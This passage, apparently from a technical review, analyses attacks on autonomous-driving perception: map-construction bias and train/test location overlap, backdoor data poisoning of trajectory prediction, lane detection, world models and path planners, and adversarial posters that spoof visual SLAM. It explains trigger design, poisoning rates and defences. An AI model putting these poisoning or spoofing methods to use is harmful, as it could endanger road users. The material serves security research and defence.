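Lou and colleagues attribute the bias first to the training data. Of the 10,305 nuScenes training frames they examined, 2,471, or 24%, showed asymmetric roads. They also measured MapTR's uncertainty by running it repeatedly with random parts of the network switched off and checking how much its predictions varied. The uncertainty was 0.178 when MapTR mistook an asymmetric scene for a symmetric one and 0.464 when it predicted an asymmetric one. A system that relied on this measure to warn of errors would probably miss many of these mistakes.

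The second cause is that the decoder uses each predicted line as context for the others. When a light or vehicle hides one edge, the decoder relies more on the opposite edge and may copy its shape. This usually helps, because most roads have similar edges on both sides.

The third is that the model represents each line as 20 points, with no rule limiting how they move relative to one another. A small disturbance can therefore turn a curve into a straight line.

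### Fine-tuning on asymmetric roads

As a defence, Lou and colleagues trained MapTR further on the 2,471 asymmetric frames. Its score for road edges in asymmetric scenes without an attack rose from 48.9 to 52.7, and its score for lane dividers from 54.2 to 63.6. Under attack, the results were mixed:

| Attack | Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road straightening, light | Unreachable destinations | 44% | 33% |
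| Road straightening, panel | Unreachable destinations | 44% | 41% |
| Early turn, light | Unsafe paths | 26% | 21% |
| Early turn, panel | Unsafe paths | 17% | 18% |

Training only on forks and merges could make a model predict them on ordinary roads, but Lou and colleagues do not report how the fine-tuned model performs on symmetric roads. Suppose 80% of scenes are symmetric, and fine-tuning cuts the error rate on asymmetric scenes from 31% to 20% but raises it on symmetric scenes from 19% to 25%. The overall error rate would rise from 21.4% to 24%. Mixing ordinary frames into the fine-tuning data should reduce this risk.

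The paper also does not compare this with the result of the same amount of extra training on randomly chosen frames. The improvement is consistent with asymmetric roads having been under-represented, but some of it may come from longer training.

### Test roads that also appear in the training set

In nuScenes and Argoverse 2, the two datasets that studies of online map construction use most, training and test drives often pass along the same streets. Lilja and colleagues (2023), in *Localization Is All You Evaluate*, measured this overlap, then divided the data again so that the training and test sets covered different areas:

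| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames within 5 m of a training frame, original division | 85.5% | 41.9% |
| Test frames within 5 m of a training frame, separated areas | 1.1% | 0% |
| Score of the model MapTRv2, original division | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| Score of MapTRv2, separated areas | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| Score of MapTRv2, different cities or districts | 21.4 | 45.5 |

The fall was probably smaller on Argoverse 2 because that dataset covers six cities and nuScenes covers two. *Mapping like a Skeptic* (2025) gives the same explanation for models' higher scores on Argoverse 2.

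On the original division, a model can do well by recognising a street and recalling its layout. Lilja and colleagues show an example of MapTR drawing the edge of a side road that no camera could see. They also trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives. This raised its score by up to 24.9 points on the original division, but by no more than 0.7 on separated areas.

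That result casts doubt on the fine-tuning defence. Lou and colleagues fine-tuned MapTR on nuScenes training frames and tested it on validation frames, 79.4% of which lie within 5 metres of a training frame. Some of the improvement may therefore come from memorising particular forks. Repeating the test with training and validation frames from separate areas would show how much of the improvement carries over to new places.

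Overlap between training and test locations also inflates driving scores. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, studied NAVSIMv1, a benchmark for models that plan a path directly from sensor data. In its original split, 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. The researchers trained each model once on that split and once on a split that kept training and test areas apart, then compared the two versions on the same 7,941 scenes, which neither had seen in training.

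Three models that used sensors scored 3.4 to 6.1 points lower when trained on areas separate from the test areas, mainly because they left the road or came close to other objects more often. A baseline without sensors lost 1.5 points. DiffusionDrive lost the most. Its score fell by 6.9 points in places that a drive in the original training set had passed in the same direction, and by 0.7 points elsewhere.

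The maps that DiffusionDrive drew show the same effect. After training on the original division, it drew lane centre lines slightly more accurately on ground hidden from the sensors (an overlap of 0.354) than on visible ground (0.324). After training on separated areas, the overlaps fell to 0.097 on hidden ground and 0.129 on visible ground.

Researchers disagree about how much this memory matters for driving. Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the NAVSIM training data, found no loss for one model on a benchmark that partly uses re-rendered scenes, and concluded that memorised locations were unlikely to explain driving performance. Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with two other models, which lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. The sensor-free baseline also lost 3.3 points there, so memory probably does not explain the whole loss. Poh and colleagues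 did not test whether the effect persists in re-rendered scenes.

Remembering streets can help a robotaxi that always drives in the same district, much as a stored map does. But the remembered layout may be wrong after roadworks, and a score that depends on it is weak evidence of how the car would drive in another city.

Some newer studies, including *MapLightning* (2026), separate the training and test areas by default. Others still report results on the original split, where these areas overlap. *ReSMap* (2026) reports a score of 84.9 on the original nuScenes split but warns that the overlap may make models seem better at handling new places than they are.

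### Dataset checks that would have exposed the flaws

Counting road types before training would have revealed how few asymmetric scenes nuScenes contains. The rule that Lou and colleagues used to find targets can do most of the counting, because it compares the curvature of road edges that the dataset already includes. The count should cover distinct places as well as frames, because nuScenes has about 40 labelled frames per drive, so 2,471 asymmetric frames could come from as few as 62 drives.

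Developers can't tell from a count of forks whether the training data contains enough of them, so they also need separate scores for each road type. Without an attack, MapTR scored 60.4 for road edges in symmetric scenes and 48.9 in asymmetric ones. An average weighted 80 to 20 toward symmetric scenes would be about 58, which would hide the lower score in asymmetric scenes.

Developers can check that training and test data are geographically separate by measuring the distance from each test frame to the nearest training frame. A minimum of 5 metres is too short to rule out shared roads. The predicted map typically covers an area 60 metres long, so two frames 20 metres apart on a straight street can share two thirds of it. Assigning whole districts to either training or testing, with a gap between them, avoids most of this overlap. Developers can also score the model separately on ground hidden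 from the car's sensors, where high accuracy suggests that it has memorised the place.

A label audit compares a random sample of labels with the images. To find missing roads, the auditor must choose locations from the images, because a sample of mapped roads cannot include roads the map lacks. If 5% of roads are missing, a check of 400 randomly chosen roads would usually give an estimate within about 2 percentage points of that share. The auditor should also record the direction in which each label is shifted from the image, to reveal any constant offset.

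Test labels need the same audit. Mnih and Hinton found that their noise-tolerant network sometimes scored below an ordinary one on a test set with misaligned road labels, probably because it confidently marked roads in their true positions.

Auditing a small sample can measure common errors but will usually miss rare ones. If a dataset of 100,000 labelled images contained 20 planted examples, an audit of 400 images would have about an 8% chance of including any of them.

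## Hidden triggers planted in driving datasets

Researchers have planted backdoors in several parts of an automated car's software, most often by poisoning 5% or 10% of the training data.

### How a model learns a backdoor

Planting a backdoor and using it takes five steps:

1. The attacker adds the trigger to a small share of the training examples. It might be an object on the road or an unusual movement by a nearby car.
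2. The attacker makes sure that the trigger always comes with the desired output, usually by changing the correct answer in those examples.
3. The developer trains the model on all the data. The model can fit the planted examples only by linking the trigger to the attacker's output, so training strengthens that link.
4. The developer tests the model on recordings without the trigger, and it scores about as well as a clean model.
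5. Once the model is in use, the attacker puts the trigger in front of it.

A simplified model shows why a few examples can be enough. Suppose it forecasts how far a car will move sideways over the next few seconds:

$$\hat y = g(x) + v\,t$$

Here $g(x)$ is the forecast from ordinary information such as speed and lane direction, $t$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not, and $v$ is the weight that training gives the trigger. The attacker plants $n$ examples in which the car moves $s$ metres further sideways than it really did. In $k$ honest examples, the same pattern happens to occur and the car moves normally. If $g(x)$ already fits the honest data, the value of $v$ with the smallest squared error is

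$$v = \frac{n}{n+k}\,s$$

With $s$ = 3 metres and 50 planted examples, $v$ is 3 metres if no clean examples contain the pattern, 1.5 metres if 50 do, and 0.15 metres if 950 do. Clean examples without the pattern do not appear in the formula, so adding a million of them would not weaken the link. These examples also make up nearly all of a normal test set, and the backdoor has no effect on them because $t$ is 0.

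A real neural network uses many of the same weights to detect the trigger and to make its other predictions, so planted examples can disturb those predictions. Training may also fail to pick up a trigger that appears only a few times.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

For an image classifier, the attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that it classifies correctly. A model with an effective, well-hidden backdoor scores high on both.

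A predicted path is never exactly right, so researchers have to decide how large an error counts. Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli (2023), in *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction*, used the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the predicted positions $\hat p_t$ and the true positions $p_t$ over $T$ time steps:

$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p_t - p_t\rVert$$

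The researchers compared the poisoned model's error on each example with that of a clean model. Without the trigger, a prediction counted as correct if the poisoned model's error was less than 0.5 metres higher. With the trigger, an attack counted as successful if the error was more than 1 metre higher. They chose 1 metre because a car 1.7 metres wide has that much room on each side when centred in a 3.7-metre lane.

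This attack success rate counts any large error as a success, even if the predicted path is not the one the attacker wanted. It therefore measures how often an attacker can disrupt a prediction, which is easier than controlling it.

### Who could alter a driving dataset

Car companies do not normally let the public upload drives to their training data, whereas anyone can edit OpenStreetMap. *Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*, by Ding, Tian and colleagues, describes three ways an attacker could still plant a poisoned model. An insider could add or replace training examples, especially if the company keeps collecting data from outside. An intruder could break into the training system or the cloud service that hosts it. An attacker could also publish a poisoned model and wait for a company with little money or expertise to adapt it. In the paper's example, a poisoned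 network that removes raindrops from camera images also turned a red traffic light green.

Attackers can also plant triggers through shared data. Xiong and Jagannathan (2024), in *Manipulating Neural Path Planners via Slight Perturbations*, point out that anyone can contribute to some public robotics datasets, and that people publish trained models online without any audit. Liu and colleagues warn that if a developer uses a poisoned model to generate artificial drives, other models trained on those drives can acquire the fault without seeing the original poisoned examples.

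Poisoning a given percentage of a dataset takes more examples when the dataset is larger. For trajectory prediction, nuScenes has about 32,000 training examples, so 5% is 1,600. In a company's collection of 10 million, 5% would be half a million, which an insider could hardly add by hand. The attacker might need far fewer, because in the simplified model above, the number needed depends on how many unpoisoned examples resemble the trigger, not on the size of the dataset. The driving studies did not test this on datasets of that size.

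### Two trajectory-prediction studies from 2023

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues described their attack as the first backdoor designed for trajectory prediction. Later that year, Messaoud, Grosse and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulating Trajectory Prediction with Backdoors*, compared several kinds of trigger and tried more defences.

| | Pourkeshavarz and colleagues | Messaoud and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
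| Trigger | Altered past movement of the car nearest the automated one | Position or movement of a car near the target, or both |
| Whose path the model gets wrong | The triggering car's | A different car's |
| Share of data poisoned | 5% to 50% | Mainly 5% to 30% |
| Models | Eight | One (Autobot) |
| Datasets | nuScenes and Argoverse | nuScenes |
| Defences tried | Limiting unusual examples' influence on training | Off-road checks, masking and clustering |

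Pourkeshavarz and colleagues assumed that the attacker could read the training data but knew nothing about the victim's model. They designed the poisoned examples on a substitute model and disguised them by bending the lanes in the accompanying map, so that the false path seemed to follow the road. These are three of their results, as ADE in metres:

| Model and dataset | Clean model | Poisoned model, no trigger | Poisoned model, trigger present |
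|---|---|---|---|
| HiVT, Argoverse | 0.66 | 0.75 | 3.67 |
| PGP, nuScenes | 0.94 | 1.06 | 2.67 |
| MMTransformer, Argoverse | 0.70 | 1.56 | 2.91 |

The paper's claim that the attack is unnoticeable is plausible for HiVT, whose normal error rose by 9 cm. But MMTransformer's normal error more than doubled, and a developer who compared it with published results would see that something was wrong. MMTransformer's clean accuracy was still 80% because that measure counts how many predictions became worse, not how much worse they became.

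Limiting the attacker to half of the training data reduced the attack success rate on HiVT only from 91% to 86%. The effect of poisoning more of the data is less certain, because the paper reports the same success rates, to two decimal places, for 10%, 20% and 50% poisoned data as for two, three and four attacking cars. At least one set is probably a misprint.

Messaoud and colleagues found that a car's position alone made a poor trigger. Many ordinary scenes in nuScenes have a car in the same place, which corresponds to a large $k$ in the simplified model. Autobot learned the link properly only when they poisoned 30% of the data, and its error on normal scenes then rose from 3.5 to 3.9 metres. Ordinary traffic could also activate such a backdoor by accident. A car braking at a random position was no better as a trigger, and with 30% of the data poisoned, the error on normal scenes exceeded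 5 metres.

A trigger that combined a position with a movement worked much better. With 5% of the data poisoned, it raised Autobot's error from 3.5 to 6.7 metres when the attacker wanted the model to predict braking, and to 4.6 metres when the attacker wanted it to predict a turn. The error on normal scenes rose by less than a metre. These errors are not comparable with HiVT's, partly because Autobot predicted six seconds ahead and HiVT three.

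The triggering car could even be behind the target, where it should have little influence on the target's next move. Autobot had learned to use any pattern that reduced its error, whether or not that pattern could plausibly affect the target's driver. The attacker's control was imprecise, though. Even when every training example contained the trigger and a braking response, the predictions missed the attacker's chosen path by more than 2 metres on average.

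### Mud and cones in lane detection

Both 2023 studies altered recorded vehicle movements. More recent attacks alter camera images, and image generators have made the changes harder to see. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (Liao, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called DBALD, which uses a diffusion model to add a natural-looking patch of mud or traffic cone to road images. The attacker also changes the lane labels in these images, so that the lane detection model learns to miss the lanes, shift them sideways or rotate them when the object is present.

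The researchers assumed an attacker with access to the training data and knowledge of the victim's model. They poisoned 10% of the images and tested four models on CULane, a dataset of mostly busy city roads:

| Model | Accuracy before poisoning | Clean accuracy after poisoning | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 75.0% | 74.2% | 76.4% |
| ADNet | 85.5% | 82.4% | 66.5% |
| SCNN | 69.8% | 68.8% | 70.7% |
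| RESA | 79.0% | 77.4% | 73.4% |

The success rate is an average across the three kinds of false output. For shifted and rotated lanes, it is the share of lane points within 20 pixels of where the attacker wanted them, and for missing lanes, the share of lanes that disappeared. On TuSimple, a dataset of simpler motorway scenes, the average ranged from 81% to 95%.

With only 1% of the images poisoned, LaneATT still shifted the lanes as intended 64% of the time, compared with 74% at 10%. According to the paper, 1% was 177 images, which one person could add in an afternoon. The researchers therefore apparently trained on about a fifth of CULane's 88,000 training images.

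Cones are common at roadworks, so a backdoor that reacted to all of them would soon attract attention. Liao and colleagues therefore gave their triggers a distinctive look and compared them with similar objects in the clean data, where they found cone-like shapes in only 129 images. A real car would pass many more of these shapes, so it might shift a lane near ordinary roadworks without any attacker present.

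### A rider missing from the predicted future

A video world model predicts the next few seconds of camera images from the last few. In some experimental driving systems, a separate action module uses the world model's internal description of that future to choose the car's path. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) planted a backdoor in the world model that makes an oncoming delivery rider in yellow vanish from the predicted future.

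Each training clip in their experiment had four input frames and four frames for the model to predict. In the poisoned clips, they inserted the rider into the input frames and left the last four as recorded, with no rider. The world model learned to predict that this rider disappears and the road ahead is clear.

The attacker does not need to falsify any driving actions. If $X$ is the recent video, $F$ the world model and $G$ the action module, the planned path is

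$$\hat A = G(F(X))$$

Shuai and colleagues trained $G$ only on genuine paths. It correctly learned to continue when $F(X)$ describes a clear road and to avoid a rider when $F(X)$ contains one. When the trigger appears, the poisoned world model describes a clear road, and $G$ outputs a path that would be safe if the road were clear. An audit of the recorded paths would find nothing wrong, because the false data is in the video.

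They tested the system on nuScenes front-camera clips in which the rider was visible in all four input frames:

| Clips poisoned | Rider missing from every predicted frame | Planned path continues when it should yield | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| 2.5% | 86.2% | 83.8% | 70.0% |
| 5% | 92.5% | 90.3% | 86.2% |

On normal clips, both poisoned models had slightly lower errors than the clean one in both predicted images and planned paths, so standard tests would not reveal the poisoning. The exact success rates are less certain because the paper does not state how many clips with the trigger were tested. Its appendix lists 28 validation clips for the 5% setting. If the last row of the table is based on those, a single clip would change each figure by almost 4 percentage points.

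The backdoor also affected similar objects. A rider in blue caused both failures in 24.6% of clips, and a yellow bicycle did so in 31.4%. Shuai and colleagues present these lower rates as evidence that the trigger is specific, but such failures could also help a developer who tests many kinds of rider notice that the model loses riders too often, even if none matched the trigger exactly. The paper doesn't report how often a clean model fails with these two objects, so it is unclear how much the backdoor raised the rates.

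### Path planners that lead a robot astray

Xiong and Jagannathan planted backdoors in neural path planners, which learn from example routes how to guide a robot across a map. A small mark on the map could make the planner trap the robot in one area, send it to the wrong place, take it to extra places or waste its energy by moving it back and forth. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the planners produced the attacker's intended behaviour on average at least 94% of the time on marked maps not used in training. Without the mark, their routes were at most about 3% longer than before the poisoning.

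### Defences built for image classes

Developers can look for poisoned examples by examining how a trained model represents them internally. For an image classifier, the developer collects the values the network computes for all images labelled "stop sign" and checks whether they form two groups. Poisoned images may form a separate group because the network recognises them by the trigger rather than the shape of the sign.

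Searching a model's internal representations for outliers works less well for paths because they have no classes to examine one at a time. A developer could group them into turns, stops and lane changes, but honest drivers also make rare movements that would look like outliers. In BadDreamer, even the outputs the model learns are real recordings. None of the five studies of backdoors in trajectory prediction, lane detection, world models and path planners reports such a search, so the method's value against these attacks is unknown.

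Pourkeshavarz and colleagues tried a related defence that limits how much each training example can change the model's parameters and adds noise to those changes. It reduced the attack success rate only from 91.1% to 88.5% on HiVT and from 78.6% to 74.0% on MMTransformer, and lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 and 2.6 percentage points respectively. The researchers attribute the weak result to how realistic their poisoned examples were.

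Messaoud and colleagues instead hid each of the other cars with 75% probability during training, so that the model could not depend on any one of them. With 10% of the data poisoned, this nearly prevented Autobot from learning the backdoor. Its predictions were on average 7.5 metres from the attacker's chosen path, only about 1 metre closer than those of a model trained on clean data. The error on normal scenes rose by roughly 10 cm. With 30% of the data poisoned, Autobot still learned the backdoor, though less accurately.

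Developers can also search for the trigger itself. For an image classifier, they look for the smallest change that makes the model assign almost any image to a given class, and repeat the search for each class. If a very small change works for one class, it is probably a trigger. Xiong and Jagannathan adapted this method to path planners by searching for the pattern $\Delta$ and its location, given by a mask $m$, that best produce a suspected behaviour:

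$$\max_{\Delta,\,m}\; \phi\big(f(m \odot M + (1-m)\odot \Delta)\big)$$

Here $M$ is a clean map, $f$ is the planner, and $\phi$ scores how closely the route matches the suspected behaviour. The mask is 1 where the map stays unchanged and 0 where the pattern replaces it, and $\odot$ multiplies the two images point by point. When the researchers knew the attacker's goal, the search recovered a clear trigger from every poisoned planner. It found no clear pattern in planners without a backdoor.

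The search failed when it was given the wrong goal. A classifier with ten classes needs only ten searches, but a robot can go wrong in countless ways. A car company could limit the search to dangerous outcomes, such as a predicted path that misses a crossing pedestrian, without guessing exactly what an attacker wanted. That would still leave many possibilities, and the search for a trigger made of movements would have to cover every way a nearby car could plausibly drive.

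Testing is also harder when the output is a path. Prediction models often produce several possible paths, and the usual score uses only the path closest to the one actually taken. Messaoud and colleagues point out that a backdoor could corrupt the others without changing this score. A planner that considers every predicted path could still react to the corrupted ones.

### Retraining and pruning a poisoned model

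A developer who suspects a backdoor can continue training the model on clean data, but this often fails. The simplified model suggests why. If the clean data does not contain the trigger, $t$ is always 0, and no example causes training to change $v$. In a real network, training on clean data changes some of the parameters that the backdoor uses, so it weakens the link without necessarily removing it. Xiong and Jagannathan do not establish the exact cause.

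| Repair | Model | Attack success rate afterwards | Effect on normal performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on clean data | Path planners | 85% to 92% | Slightly better |
| Retraining on clean data for 50 rounds | LaneATT | 64%, from 74% | Not reported |
| Removing 50 of 512 neurons | LaneATT | 74%, almost unchanged | Not reported |
| Removing 400 of 512 neurons | LaneATT | 16% | Accuracy fell from 74% to 21% |

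Pruning is meant to disable a backdoor by removing neurons that serve only the backdoor. Liao and colleagues could not do this in LaneATT without ruining the model, apparently because the neurons that responded to the trigger also helped to detect lanes.

Retraining from scratch on clean data would avoid these problems, but the developer must first know which data is clean. If the developer finds the trigger, adding many examples that pair it with correct outputs takes less work. This increases $k$ in the simplified model, which reduces the trigger's influence. Neither study of these repairs tested this approach.

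### Inspecting the data by hand

Messaoud and colleagues proposed clustering the recorded future paths so that a person could inspect fewer of them. They calculated that checking fewer than 200 examples would give a 99% chance of seeing at least one planted path, even with only 5% of the data poisoned. A random sample would need only 90 examples for the same chance, because the probability of missing every planted path is $0.95^{90}$, or just under 1%. Their calculation also used the actual share of planted paths in each cluster, which a real inspector would not know.

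Clustering could also make planted examples easier to recognise, because an inspector who might dismiss one odd braking manoeuvre as the work of an unusual driver would be more suspicious of twenty nearly identical ones together. It could be more useful when the attacker plants fewer examples, since random checks are then less likely to find them. With 20 planted examples among 100,000, an inspector would have to check about 20,600 at random for a 99% chance of seeing at least one.

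Planted examples are also hard to recognise. Three detectors of manipulated or generated images flagged fewer than 3% of the CULane images poisoned with DBALD. When Liao and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model, to look for visual anomalies in 100 poisoned images, it flagged 6% of those with cones and 3% of those with mud.

These checks looked for signs of editing in the images, but the labels were a better clue. In the poisoned examples, the labels placed lanes 60 pixels to one side, rotated them or left them out. A person could spot most of these errors by overlaying the labels on the images, and a lane detector trained on other data could search for them automatically. Clean datasets also contain label errors, so to detect poisoning, the inspector would have to notice that one kind of object appears in many of the faulty examples.

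Messaoud and colleagues checked how often the future paths left the road. About 5% did in normal examples. Planting false turns raised this to 9% when 10% of the data was poisoned and 17% when 30% was. With false braking, it stayed below 5%, because a car that brakes in its lane does not leave the road. A developer without a clean version of the dataset might also not know that 9% was too high.

Pourkeshavarz and colleagues bent the lanes to fit the false path, so checking whether the path stays on the road would not expose their attack. Many recordings cover the same streets, however, and a lane that curves in one recording but runs straight in all the others would be suspicious. For BadDreamer, playing the whole clip should show the rider disappearing between the fourth and fifth frames. Object-tracking software could flag such cases, although it would have to allow for riders who turn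 off the road or pass behind a lorry. The studies did not test these checks, which are inferred from how the attacks work.

### From recorded data to real roads

Most of the evidence comes from recordings:

| Study | Recorded data | Simulation | Real road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pourkeshavarz and colleagues | nuScenes, Argoverse | None | None |
| Messaoud and colleagues | nuScenes | None | None |
| Liao and colleagues | CULane, TuSimple | None | Images of real cones and mud |
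| Shuai and colleagues | nuScenes video with an inserted rider | None | None |
| Xiong and Jagannathan | Routes from drone video | Artificial maps and a simulated robot | None |

Liao and colleagues placed real cones on closed roads and collected 100 images by day and night. The LaneATT model, which they had poisoned with artificial images, shifted the detected lanes as intended 57% of the time. In 50 images with real mud, the rate was 62%. A backdoor learned from edited images can therefore respond to a real object, but the model was not steering a car, so the tests do not show how a car would behave. A car that combines many frames and checks them against a stored map might ignore a brief shift in the lanes but might follow one that lasted several seconds.

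The BadDreamer results have a similar limit. Shuai and colleagues compared planned paths with what the car should have done, but the planned path never changed what the camera saw next. On a real road, the rider would come closer and the system would have more chances to react, but those chances would not help if the backdoor erased the rider each time. A separate radar or lidar system that triggers emergency braking might still stop the car, since it would not rely on the world model.

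None of these studies reports a planted backdoor in a deployed driving system, but they tested only research models, so they cannot rule one out. A backdoor would also be hard to identify after a crash, because investigators might see only that the model failed to predict a rider, which clean models sometimes do too. To distinguish a backdoor from an ordinary error, they would need access to the training data and would have to repeat the scene with and without the suspected trigger. Messaoud and colleagues recommend checking existing datasets for planted patterns now, since models already in use may have learned from them.

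## Altered camera views in place recognition and map building

Planting a backdoor requires access to a model's training data. An attacker without that access can still change what a robot's camera sees, for example by putting up a poster. If the robot is building a map, any resulting error can remain in the map long after the robot has passed the poster.

### How a camera image becomes a position

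In visual place recognition, a neural network converts each image into a descriptor, a long list of numbers that should be similar for two views of the same place. If $q$ is the descriptor of the current image and $r_i$ that of stored image $i$, the system picks

$$\hat{\imath} = \arg\min_i \lVert q - r_i \rVert$$

and reports the position recorded with that image. Different places can have similar descriptors, as with two identical office corridors. Engineers call this perceptual aliasing.

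SLAM builds the map while the robot moves. Xu, Deng and colleagues, in *Controllable Spoofing Attacks on Visual SLAM in Robotic Vehicles*, describe how common camera-based systems work:

1. In each frame, the software finds distinctive points, such as corners, and matches them to points already on the map. It then calculates the camera position that best fits these matches.
2. It saves some frames as keyframes. Each keyframe can add points to the map and leads to small corrections of nearby positions.
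3. It compares new keyframes with earlier ones. If it recognises a place, it links the two keyframes and adjusts the whole path and map to fit. This is loop closure.

Loop closure is useful because every calculated movement contains a small error, and these errors add up over a long drive.

### How one false match bends a map

Suppose a robot drives 20 metres down a corridor and back, saving a keyframe every 10 metres. It measures its four movements as 10, 10, −9 and −9 metres, so it calculates that it has stopped 2 metres from where it started. Then it recognises the starting point. In a simplified form with one dimension, loop closure finds the positions $x_0$ to $x_4$ that minimise

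$$\sum_{i=1}^{4} (x_i - x_{i-1} - u_i)^2 + (x_4 - x_0)^2$$

where $u_i$ is the measured movement before keyframe $i$. The sum keeps the positions close to the measured movements, and the last term pulls the end towards the start. The best solution divides the 2-metre mismatch equally among the five terms, at 0.4 metres each.

Now suppose the robot drives 40 metres in one direction and stops at a door that looks like the one where it started. The software mistakes the second door for the first. The mismatch is 40 metres, so each term takes on 8 metres of error, and every 10-metre stretch of corridor shrinks to 2 metres on the map.

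| Position in metres at keyframe | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return trip, true | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Return trip, before loop closure | 0 | 10 | 20 | 11 | 2 |
| Return trip, after a true match | 0 | 9.6 | 19.2 | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| One-way trip, true | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
| One-way trip, after a false match | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The true match reduces the largest error from 2 metres to 0.8 metres, while the false match creates an error of 32 metres on a path that the robot had measured perfectly. A room 30 metres down the corridor appears on the map at 6 metres, and any other robot that uses the map will look for it there. Real systems work in three dimensions and check a match before accepting it, but a false match that passes the checks has the same kind of effect.

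### Posters that disrupt tracking

Early attacks on visual SLAM required special hardware or used images that people could easily notice. Xu and colleagues cite a 2021 study that used 74 infrared lights in a car park and a 2022 study in which a simple textured patch passed all of ORB-SLAM's geometric checks and caused false loop closures indoors.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversary is on the Road*, hid a pattern of repeated dots in ordinary-looking advertisements. The dots stand out enough for SLAM software to track them, but look so alike that the software mistakes one for another from frame to frame. These mismatches corrupt its estimate of the camera's movement, without needing a false loop closure. The researchers assumed the attacker could record the location beforehand with the same hardware as the victim, but could not access the victim's camera.

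They tested five SLAM systems on a car in outdoor and parking-garage scenes 20 to 80 metres long, and on a small robot in indoor spaces 5 to 20 metres long. They also inserted the patterns into public recordings. These are some of the average position errors:

| Test | SLAM system | Error without attack (m) | Error under attack (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, sunny weather | ORB-SLAM3 | 2.6 | 9.4 |
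| Car, rural area | ORB-SLAM3 | 13.9 | 25.4 |
| Car, more than ten moving objects | ORB-SLAM3 | 13.2 | 14.1 |
| Robot, corridor | ORB-SLAM3 | 1.5 | 7.0 |
| Recorded city drive | DynaSLAM | 3.3 | 23.2 |

The paper's headline claim of errors "up to 713%" appears to come from the last row, where the error under attack was 713% of the normal error, an increase of 613%.

Some of the systems performed badly even without an attack. An error of 13.9 metres would already put a car off the road, so the rural result does not show how much a poster would disrupt a system accurate enough for driving. In heavy rain, three of the five systems lost track of their position with no poster present. *SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) presents software for measuring such limits. It adds conditions such as fog to recorded drives, specified in units such as metres of visibility, and searches for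 the severity at which a SLAM system fails.

In one demonstration, Chen and colleagues had the small robot steer by its SLAM results towards a point 8.5 metres down a straight corridor. A patch on a rubbish bin made the software calculate that the corridor curved, and the robot turned towards the wall.

The researchers' defence looks for areas with unusually dense texture. A neural network trained to reproduce normal textures flags any texture it reproduces badly, and the SLAM software then gives less weight to points in dense areas. In 100 driving scenes, the detector caught 36 of 38 attacks and raised no false alarms in the other 62. With so few scenes, the actual false alarm rate could still be almost 5%. The defence reduced ORB-SLAM3's error under attack in the city centre from 17.4 to 10.2 metres, which is still large. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could design patches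 that look more like normal textures.

Using a neural network to find the distinctive points does not necessarily protect a SLAM system. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) reports that a system with a learned point detector was vulnerable to attack in tests on a public dataset, even though the attacker had no access to the detector's internal workings.

### Planted look-alikes and false loop closures

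Chen and colleagues' posters made position estimates inaccurate but did not let the attacker choose the false position. SLAMTricker, a later attack by Xu and colleagues, can make a SLAM system mistake one chosen place for another. It searches recordings of the victim's route for two places that look somewhat alike, but not enough for the software to confuse them. The attacker then adds the same pattern to both places, which raises their similarity above the threshold for loop closure.

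The researchers tested ORB-SLAM2, ORB-SLAM3 and DynaSLAM on four public datasets, repeating each attack 20 times. In one recorded drive, a patterned truck visible at two places made the software move the car's calculated position from one place to the other. False loop closures were harder to cause in two indoor datasets because the small halls where they were recorded had few similar places. The paper gives success rates only in charts and does not report the position error from false loop closures in metres.

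The researchers also tested a wheeled robot running ORB-SLAM3 in an outdoor corridor, where it could normally tell two stretches of white wall apart. After they placed the same patterned board at both, the software closed a false loop at the second wall, calculated that the robot was at the first wall, and drew a wrong map. This test reproduces the corridor example on a real robot. The paper does not say how far the map was distorted.

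SLAMTricker can also disrupt a robot by covering most of the points that its camera is tracking. In one test, this made the robot stop using its current position and search for a new one, which took about 12 seconds. In another, the researchers projected a tree onto a wall and then moved the image sideways. The software interpreted this as the robot moving, and the robot hit a wall while trying to correct its path. New objects placed on a route between two visits can stop the software from recognising a place it has already mapped, which is the opposite of a false loop closure. Xu and colleagues consider this failure harder to exploit, because the robot usually gets more chances to recognise the place as it drives on.

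The attacks depend on the victim following a predictable route, and they were not tested in strong sunlight, rain or crowds. A delivery robot that repeats the same route every day would be an easier target than a car that could take any street.

### Corrupting a place's descriptor

Malone, Claxton and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks and Detection in Visual Place Recognition for Safer Robot Navigation*, studied what kinds of interference cause place recognition to fail. Instead of altering images, they changed part of the descriptor that a network had already computed from each image. They compared four sources for the false values:

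- one random value, repeated throughout the altered part
- a different random value for each number
- values from an earlier camera image on the same drive
- values from a stored image of a random place

The three place-recognition networks tested largely withstood random values. Values from earlier camera images did about the same damage or slightly more, while values from stored images caused by far the largest errors. Applying each type to scattered numbers or to one continuous block made little difference.

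Geometry explains why random noise does so little. If an attacker adds noise $n$ to descriptor $q$, the squared distance to stored image $i$ becomes

$$\lVert q+n-r_i\rVert^2 = \lVert q-r_i\rVert^2 + \lVert n\rVert^2 + 2\,n\cdot(q-r_i)$$

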